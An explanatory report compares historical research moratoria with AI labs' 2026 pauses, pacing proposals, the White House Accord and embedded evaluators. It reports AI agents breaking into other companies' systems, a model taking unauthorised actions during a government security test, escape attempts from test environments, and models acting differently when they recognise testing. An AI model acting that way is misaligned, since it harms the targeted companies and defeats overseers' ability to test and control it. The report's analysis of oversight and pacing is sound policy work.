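Other researchers faced heavier penalties. Charles Thomas of Harvard thought the dangers were imaginary but followed the safety rules anyway. The NIH still suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months while it investigated missing paperwork. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without telling them he was using it. He had resisted outside review because he wanted to keep his ideas from competitors. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. Cook-Deegan considered this a fitting punishment for someone who may have wanted to enhance his reputation.

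### The bird flu pause of 2012

By 2012, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them. In 2011 two teams created forms that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered an H5N1 virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread by itself. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison put a modified H5N1 protein on the virus behind the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In December the US government's biosecurity advisers asked both journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the work.

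On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They wanted to give governments and other scientists time to discuss the risks. The 60 days ended without agreed rules, so the researchers extended the pause with no new end date.

The researchers lifted the pause on January 23, 2013, but only for countries that had decided how to regulate the work. The United States had not, so researchers with American funding waited about another month. No signatory is known to have broken the pause.

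Both papers were published during the pause. In March 2012 the advisers accepted revised versions, unanimously in Kawaoka's case and by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's, which also needed a Dutch export licence, in June. The two teams had finished their main experiments before the pause, so neither had to give up its claim to a discovery, but both gave up a year of follow-up work. Kawaoka had argued that this work was urgent because natural strains might develop similar mutations.

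Both teams also relied on NIH money, and defying the pause could have cost them future grants. In October 2014 the US government itself stopped funding this kind of research on flu and two coronaviruses, and did not resume for three years.

### Heritable gene editing

CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made it much easier to change the genes of human embryos. Any child born from an edited embryo could pass the changes on. In December 2015 scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit on the subject in Washington. Its organising committee wrote that it would be "irresponsible" to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the use. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, chaired the committee.

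The statement supported laboratory research on embryos. It set no date for reviewing the restriction and did not say who would judge whether society had agreed.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, did not wait, and in November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known something of his plans but had not made them public. Being first seems to have been part of his motive. *MIT Technology Review* reported that his team wrote in an ethics document that it hoped to stand out in an increasingly competitive field.

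Other scientists condemned the experiment, journals declined to publish it, and He's university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Hardly anyone disputes that he was first, but he did not receive the esteem that usually goes with priority. These consequences may deter others, but they came too late to affect the twins.

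In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on births from edited human embryos. They included Paul Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. They proposed that governments commit to allowing no such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice and consulted others. Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, did not sign and preferred strict regulation. Governments never adopted the worldwide moratorium, although many countries already prohibited the practice.

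### Why some agreements held

The table compares the agreements that researchers reached, or that organisers announced, in each field.

| | Fission papers, from 1940 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Bird flu, 2012–13 | Gene editing, 2015–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | American physicists and journals | Molecular biologists worldwide | A few specialist flu laboratories | Any capable laboratory and fertility clinic |
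| How visible a breach would be | Very, since it meant publishing | Hard to see inside a laboratory | Hard to see until publication | Hard to see before a birth |
| Who could punish | Journals could refuse the paper | Mainly the NIH | Mainly the NIH | Employers and courts, afterwards |
| How long it lasted | Until after the war | About seven months | One year, planned as 60 days | No end date |
| Credit for those who waited | Original dates recorded | No special protection | Main papers appeared during the pause | None |
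| Known breaches | None after the committee began | None | None | He Jiankui |

Having few participants helps but isn't enough. In early 1939 only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing the crucial neutron experiment, and they still failed to agree. The 1974 moratorium held among far more laboratories.

In 1939, protecting credit wasn't enough to persuade Joliot-Curie to hold back his work. Szilard's plan offered him a recorded date, much as Breit's later did for American authors. But Breit was writing in the summer of 1940, when German troops were defeating France, and on behalf of a national committee. He also had the journals' cooperation, so American authors had few other places to publish. Weart thinks the French might have taken the 1939 plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had proposed it.

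The recombinant DNA and bird flu pauses both lasted a year or less, and their organisers promised from the start that the pauses would be temporary. Cook-Deegan compares such a pause to the caution flag in motor racing, which makes every driver hold position for a few laps. He thought scientists would have resisted a permanent limit much more strongly. The flu researchers' experience suggests that people who join a short pause may accept an extension, though some might have refused to join if they had known it would last a year.

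Agreements to hold back work were most at risk when a researcher was close to a particular prize. Berg's committee asked for restraint when the technique was about a year old and its rewards were still uncertain. But the UCSF team kept working with its clones when it was close to an important gene, and He Jiankui wanted to be the first to produce a gene-edited baby. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a lab keeps an agreement through ordinary periods but breaks it when a famous theorem is within reach.

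Cook-Deegan concludes that moratoria generally work but that isolated individuals may violate them. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm one violator can do. A single careless gene-splicing experiment turned out to be harmless, but an AI company that kept training while the others stopped could gain a lead they would struggle to close, giving them more reason to abandon the agreement.

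### Applying these cases to AI companies

The biologists in 1974 stopped two kinds of experiment and could do other research in the meantime. An AI company that stopped making its models more capable would stop much of the work its investors are paying for, and might lose customers to a competitor. Joliot-Curie's team, which refused to wait, was in a somewhat similar position because it needed priority to attract money for nuclear power.

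Funders are also less likely to restrain companies. The NIH could withhold grants from scientists who broke its guidelines, but a frontier lab's investors are more likely to want it to go faster. Public funders lose their influence when private money is available. From 1980 the US government effectively stopped funding research on in vitro fertilisation. Private clinics continued the research, and Cook-Deegan quotes a 1988 congressional report saying that the government, by ending its funding, had lost its most direct means of influencing the work.

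Rivalry between countries may be an even bigger problem. It helped Breit keep papers from Germany, but it also made the Americans work faster on the bomb. At Asilomar, a Soviet delegate said a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. At the time, the Soviet government was expanding a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. A government that fears a foreign competitor might likewise welcome secrecy about AI research but oppose any slowdown.

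On the other hand, there are only a handful of frontier labs, and a large training run would be much harder to hide than embryo editing or a few cloned bacteria. He Jiankui needed only a small team, some embryos and a cooperative clinic. A large training run uses buildings full of chips, a great deal of electricity and many employees, some of whom may later work for a competitor.

Chip makers and data-centre operators could also play a role like that of the journal editors in 1940. Weart notes that nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office, so persuading one editor removed the need to persuade many authors separately. But a chip maker would lose sales by refusing an order, whereas Tate's journal lost little by withholding a paper, so a government would probably have to require chip makers to refuse.

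Protecting credit would be harder for AI labs than it was for the physicists, because a dated receipt or a file fingerprint can't give a lab credit for theorems it would have proved if it had trained a stronger model.

An agreement to stop training would also have to cover the use of anything earlier training had produced. After Ullrich destroyed his bacteria, the UCSF team kept the purified insulin DNA. Rutter and Goodman had written to each other that further work on it was acceptable because any danger lay in the living clones. The judge disagreed and treated use of the DNA as equivalent to use of the banned plasmid. Similarly, an AI lab could shut down a training run but keep the unfinished model and use it to develop the next one.

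## What rival labs have held back or promised to hold back

Frontier labs began holding back some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their AI agents broke into other companies' systems. By early December they had delayed some training, kept some models from the public and withheld a set of research results. They had also proposed or promised several other restraints, most of which had not yet taken effect.

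### Amodei's three steps

Before Amodei made his proposal, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, and their companies endorsed it within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

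On September 12, Amodei set out a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors, employee-like access to check its safety practices and commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

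Anthropic immediately committed to working with embedded evaluators, which it could do without anyone else's consent, and had begun doing so by late November. Amodei offered to slow progress only if others joined, because limits on progress depended on rival labs and governments.

Amodei also explained why he supported a slowdown now and not in 2023, when others first called for a pause. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so he thought studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He was particularly worried by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet.

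Altman, Musk and Hassabis said they agreed, but their statements did not commit any of them to a limit or a date. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, opposed a slowdown. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips for AI data centres.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The company signatories were Amodei, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training frontier models should set up:

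- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

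The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord created no legal requirements, although it said laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

None of the four layers limits how fast a lab may train stronger models, which is presumably why Huang could sign. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

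The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published some that it had agreed with the six companies. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The deadlines are voluntary, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, anyone will soon be able to see whether six rivals have kept an undemanding joint promise.

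### A limit measured by perplexity

Altman and Brockman made a more ambitious proposal on November 30. According to TNW, they wanted labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab could pass one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

Such limits need a measure, and Pachocki suggested perplexity. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the *n* tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

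(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a text reads "The cat sat on the mat", and a model that has seen "The cat sat" gives "on" a probability of 1/2, "the" 1/2 and "mat" 1/16. These multiply to 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave "mat" a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Models with lower perplexity are generally more capable, so labs would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

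Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki himself named. One is that perplexity is hard to compare across labs, because their models may divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats "notebook" as a single token with a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. If another splits it into "note" and "book" and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although both models assign the whole word the same probability. Labs could avoid this problem by measuring uncertainty per character on the same text.

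The other difficulties are harder to fix. A perplexity figure doesn't show whether a model can design a weapon or deceive its supervisors, for example. It also doesn't reflect improvements that labs make after pretraining. And because some of what people write is unpredictable, perplexity can fall only so far. Nobody knows how far, so nobody knows how much further progress a given limit would allow.

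Larsen and his co-authors, who work with the AI Futures Project, added that labs could game a perplexity limit by making their models look worse, the opposite of what they usually have reason to do on benchmarks. They observed that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, yet it would be bad at predicting ordinary text. If one token in 100 contained a Z, and the model gave each of those a probability of one in a million, its perplexity would rise from 4 to about 4.5 with hardly any loss of useful ability. They still thought it would be good if labs agreed not to train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months, but they preferred other ways of pacing.

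Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. This is the most serious objection, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both named their reinforcement learning as a source of the summer's break-ins. A limit on perplexity alone could lead labs to do more of the training that had taught their agents to pursue scores recklessly.

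Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the two labs may not disagree much. Both also published figures that a competitor could learn from. But a lab can support pacing in general and object to every particular limit, and the labs had not agreed on any limit when Kaplan wrote. Agreeing on one would be harder if their figures differed much, since a limit at the leader's current level would stop the leader while everyone else caught up.

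### Training that the labs paused or delayed

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some, but not all, of its training for two weeks in August 2026. At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

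Each company had a specific problem to fix. Nolan reported that OpenAI added tools to alert its staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolved the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system to block attempts to escape from a test environment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than decisions each company made after something had gone wrong.

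On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* another delay at Anthropic, which had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. It was not responding to an incident. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

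As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after finishing a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, so that people have time to understand each model before it helps build the next. He also wants the government to be able to block the training or use of models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities.

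Amodei still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic therefore continues smaller-scale research during the delay.

### How much time the delay gains

The AI Futures Project estimated that postponing the pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the postponement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought the model behind the estimate slightly understated the effect.

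The effect is so small because research and development continue. While the large run is delayed, Anthropic's researchers can test better training methods in smaller experiments and keep improving their existing models. The run that starts in January should then produce a better model than one started in November would have, which would make up for most of the lost time.

Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up, because it applies to every new model. If a lab needed five new models to reach superintelligence, the waits would total 70 days. The lab would actually lose less time than that, because during each wait it could keep using its previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock (2026) made a similar calculation in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

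| Length of wait | Delay to AI that can fully automate AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock, and the others come from Lifland. Both used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the results, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. But even a 60-day wait would gain only about a third of a year in this model, less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

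Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Such a pause would stop the work that lets a lab make up for a late training run, so it would set the lab back much more than a delay in training alone.

### Models kept from the public

Labs have also held back models they had already trained. On September 1, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity capabilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

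OpenAI did not release the stronger model behind its Navier-Stokes proof. If Astra was dangerous enough to restrict, that model was probably more dangerous, so caution is a plausible reason for withholding it. But OpenAI had started training it less than two weeks before announcing the proof, so it would hardly have been ready for customers anyway.

Keeping the model internal may even have helped OpenAI win credit, because mathematicians who might have used it to solve those problems first had no access to it. OpenAI was willing to withhold the model from others, but its refusal to stop testing internal models on advanced mathematics showed that it would not stop using the model to compete.

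Anthropic announced a broader restriction on November 30. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters for blocking dangerous requests improve. The pause could cost the company substantial revenue if it lasts. But Anthropic can still use unreleased models to prove theorems, apparently even during the 14-day wait, which covers only research on capabilities.

### The cryptography findings

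The best test so far of whether labs will give up credit comes from cryptography, the mathematics used to keep data private and verify who sent a message. Much of it relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A researcher who found a weakness in the methods that protect the internet could expect lasting fame.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had results of this kind and did not publish them. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

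The labs reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On December 2, three federal bodies announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, issued its own, more alarming notice the same day. The NSA described "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while the joint statement reported no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the conflicting warnings unsettled markets, and the labs and the administration coordinated their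 next statements to calm people.

Both labs restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They have not named the affected algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They are also moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

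Anthropic publishes cryptographic results when it considers them safe. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. The company therefore habitually claimed credit for this kind of work, but did not do so when the findings were dangerous.

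### Credit without the details

OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed not to publish "exact discovery timelines". This may be for security, because the dates could help others work out which model made the discovery and how long it took. The agreement also prevents either lab from publicly claiming to have been first. The only sign of competition is that each company lists its own name first in its copy of the statement.

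An announcement without details gives the companies much of the credit they want. Customers and investors have learned that both labs' models can find flaws that human experts had missed, and the government has confirmed that the discoveries are real. The scientists who made the discoveries gain much less, because other cryptographers can't check the work, build on it or name a theorem after them. If a university group published the same weakness next month, it would get most of the academic credit, unless the labs could prove they already had the result.

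The labs could probably withhold their results and still settle later who found what. The government presumably has dated records of what each lab reported, like the receipt dates on the withheld plutonium papers. A lab could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its full report. The labs could then release the work once most systems have moved to the new standards. Neither company has said it will do this.

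The announcement leaves some danger, because attackers can learn from it that such weaknesses exist and that AI models can find them. Even a mostly false rumour was enough for OpenAI to start work on Navier-Stokes, and a hostile government now has official confirmation to act on. The labs made this knowledge less useful by not naming an algorithm. Complete silence would have been safer only if people could have been persuaded to replace their encryption without being told why.

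### The request to pause the research

In early December, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both labs to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The labs did not announce a pause in their December 5 statement. Their restrictions on access may partly meet the second request, but they defended the research itself, arguing that testing models before release shows what the models can do and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

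The statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research. She argued that discoveries may not stay within one country or a few labs, so if legitimate researchers stop, adversaries may find the same weaknesses without defenders knowing about them.

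This is a strong argument about cryptography, but how strong depends on how far behind the adversaries are. If nobody else could find the weaknesses for a year, a pause of a few weeks would do defenders little harm. The labs also had an interest in quoting the argument, since it supports what they already wanted to do.

The need to find dangers first is a weaker argument against slowing AI training than against slowing the search for encryption flaws. An encryption flaw exists whether or not anyone looks for it, so finding it first helps the defender. A dangerous model doesn't exist until someone trains it, so a lab that trains one early creates a risk as well as learning about it. The argument applies to training only to the extent that a rival would soon build an equally dangerous model, and Amodei rejects a full stop because he thinks a rival would do so.

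Withholding these findings was easier for the labs than slowing down would be. Both had results, so neither was letting the other win. Publishing could have harmed their own customers, and the government was watching. The need for secrecy should also fade as systems move to the new standards. The labs gave up publication, but when the government reportedly asked them to give up research, they did not announce that they would.

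### Which acts were coordinated, and what they cost

The table leaves out proposals and the Accord, under which no lab has agreed to hold back any training, model or result.

| When (2026) | What the lab held back | Alone or together | Apparent cost to its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some training, for two weeks | Alone | Little |
| Summer | Anthropic: training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Alone | Unclear |
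| September and October | OpenAI: release of the model behind its proofs | Alone | None in mathematics |
| From November | Anthropic: its next pretraining run, for at least six weeks | Alone | Days, if the estimate is right |
| From November 30 | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Alone | Possibly customers, but not capabilities |
| From November 30 | Anthropic: use of each new model for capabilities research, for 14 days | Alone | Weeks, if it continues |
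| By December 5 | Both: details of the cryptographic weaknesses | Together, and with the US government | None relative to each other |

The labs coordinated what they said about cryptography, but each decided by itself when to hold back training. The two summer pauses came close together because both labs had similar accidents and faced similar pressure from their staff. No public evidence suggests that either lab made its pause conditional on the other's.

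None of these acts has clearly made a lab lose its lead. OpenAI paused some training in August, but by August 28 it was training the model that solved Navier-Stokes eight days later. Anthropic had its own pause that summer and still proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but said that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has little choice.

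Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the November delay, Parekh wrote, citing Reuters. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had been listed on the stock market for only 11 days, after a record share sale that raised $81 billion. The rise is evidence against the assumption that shareholders will always demand more speed, but it is weak evidence because it covers only one morning's trading, and investors may have judged, like the AI Futures Project, that the delay would hardly slow the company down.

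Anthropic's decision in January on whether to extend its delay will be more informative. If its safety work is behind schedule and OpenAI has pulled ahead by then, an extension would hurt Anthropic's competitive position. Anthropic has said it is prepared to extend the delay.

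## Who would stop first, who would check, and whether the law allows it

Anthropic's November delay did not depend on what other labs did, and the AI Futures Project thinks the delay will set the company back only a few days. A lab that alone stopped all work on stronger models would risk far more. Around the start of November 2026, several writers began arguing over whether a lab should take that risk or stop only if its rivals do too.

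### Stopping alone or waiting for the others

The blogger Scott Alexander started the argument with "Against SURA", a post on the forum LessWrong. He coined the name SURA, which stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition. On this view, a company that takes the danger of AI seriously must stop even if its rivals don't, and its employees should quit, even those who work on safety. A country that takes the danger seriously should unilaterally ban or heavily restrict AI progress. Alexander objected that people who hold this view have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

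His first choice is a pause that every company and government joins. His second, in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), is that "the most alignment-pilled companies work out a pause among themselves". By "alignment-pilled" he means convinced that keeping advanced AI under control is a serious problem. These companies would first build up a lead over less careful ones. When AI was about to become really dangerous, they would stop together, use that lead to make one system safe, and release it just before the others caught up.

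Suppose two careful labs are level and the next lab is six months behind. If both stop, they have up to six months for safety work. If only one stops, the other may build the dangerous system just as soon, and the lab that stopped will have no say in how it is built. Alexander thinks a pause by everyone probably won't happen, so he doesn't want careful labs to waste their lead.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agreed with him for an economic reason. Safety measures such as extra monitoring take money and time, which a lab can spare only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, Decker argued, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker promised that its views were independent.

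Alexander's second choice requires a lot of trust between the leading labs. If OpenAI and Anthropic were the leaders, they would have to stop at the same moment, when each was closest to the biggest prize. Researchers in past moratoria were most likely to break their word when they were close to a particular prize. Alexander accepts that the companies might not agree.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause, in which one lab stops without waiting for others. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a lab that stops but resumes training if the others don't follow. It would stop all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research too. It would move staff to alignment and products rather than dismiss them. It would define the pause to suit its own teams and projects,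 which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone, and adjust the definition as others joined.

Limiting the pause makes it a much cheaper gamble. Let *B* be what the lab gains if the others follow, *c* what it loses if they don't, and *p* the chance that they do. The pause is worth trying if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or

*p* > *c*/(*B* + *c*).

If a lab would gain ten times as much from a joint pause as it would lose from a failed three-month pause, it needs only a 9% chance that the others will follow. If it stopped for good and stood to lose as much as it would gain from a joint pause, it would need a 50% chance. But rivals who know the pause will soon end can wait and gain three months. The plan would work best on labs that already want to slow down but doubt that anyone else will.

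Irving doesn't think it is easier to get each lab to promise a conditional pause, one that begins only if others pause too. A lab that has made such a promise must decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have paused, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026, for instance, covered only some of its training. If Anthropic had promised to pause whenever OpenAI did, the two could have spent the whole two weeks arguing about whether this counted. Two labs that each promise to stop if the other stops can also both carry on without breaking their word.

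Irving's plan requires little trust at the start, because the lab that goes first limits its own loss. It is harder for that lab to tell whether the others have really followed, and it would need some way to check.

Mowshowitz agreed with Alexander that people should prepare for the possibility that a global pause never happens, and called this Alexander's strongest point. He still thought anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He expected that reasonable calls for labs to stop would help somewhat even if the race continued, though he was unsure. One reason is that people who quit the labs and explain why can raise public alarm. This argument relies on pressure from staff, voters and governments, so it requires almost no trust between the labs.

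Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to careful labs racing ahead. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he asked people to act in ways that would improve the world if everyone acted that way. A plan for the good side to get ahead fails this test, because each side thinks it is the good one. OpenAI and Anthropic could each sincerely believe that it is the careful lab and must beat the other, so both would race. Buterin claimed only medium confidence in this.

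Alexander replied that he also wants a bargain, but that the better side should not surrender when bargaining fails. He compared a unilateral pause to Ukraine giving up during a war, or a country scrapping its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace offered different comparisons, such as a company that works on AI safety and then starts building its own doomsday device because it has better people than its rival. They disagree mainly about what happens if the more careful lab wins. The better side's victory prevents the harm in Alexander's examples, but victory by either side may cause it in Pace's. Which comparisons fit better depends on whether a careful lab could make superintelligence safe in the few months its lead allowed, which nobody knows.

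Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, and wrote in his November essay that this is partly because he thinks AI can be built safely. He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic alone would decide when it applied.

In the meantime, Amodei relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a lab adopts a good practice and its competitors copy it to avoid losing staff. When someone turns down other companies for Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell those companies why. This can work between labs that distrust each other, since each copies the practice for its own benefit. He concedes that the approach works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replied that by leading, Anthropic pushes other labs to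 race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices.

Lifland doubts that US labs could slow down for long enough by themselves. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, and the US lead over China is much shorter than that. So he would pause AI research at once, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and negotiate. If China then seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This is similar to Irving's plan, but it applies to countries instead of companies.

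### What embedded evaluators can see

All these plans except a permanent unilateral stop require someone to check whether other labs have stopped. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators for this and called them the key step in making promises about pacing verifiable. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

Until recently, outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no such test could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before release. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. During a slowdown, a lab breaking the agreement would have no reason to give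 testers its secret model.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It said that some information relevant to safety, such as details of its computing power and training, is too commercially sensitive to publish. An evaluator can examine this information and publish conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

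OpenAI's programme is narrower. On September 12, the day of Amodei's proposal, Altman had promised employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to versions of the model saved during the run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The table gives the terms of three other arrangements.

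| Evaluator | Arrangement | What it can examine | What it can't freely publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools and non-public data | Some sensitive findings, which Anthropic can redact |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | Confidential details, and anything staff say that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish itself |
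| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including their written reasoning, and selected tests and records | Confidential details, and any results about models used only inside OpenAI |

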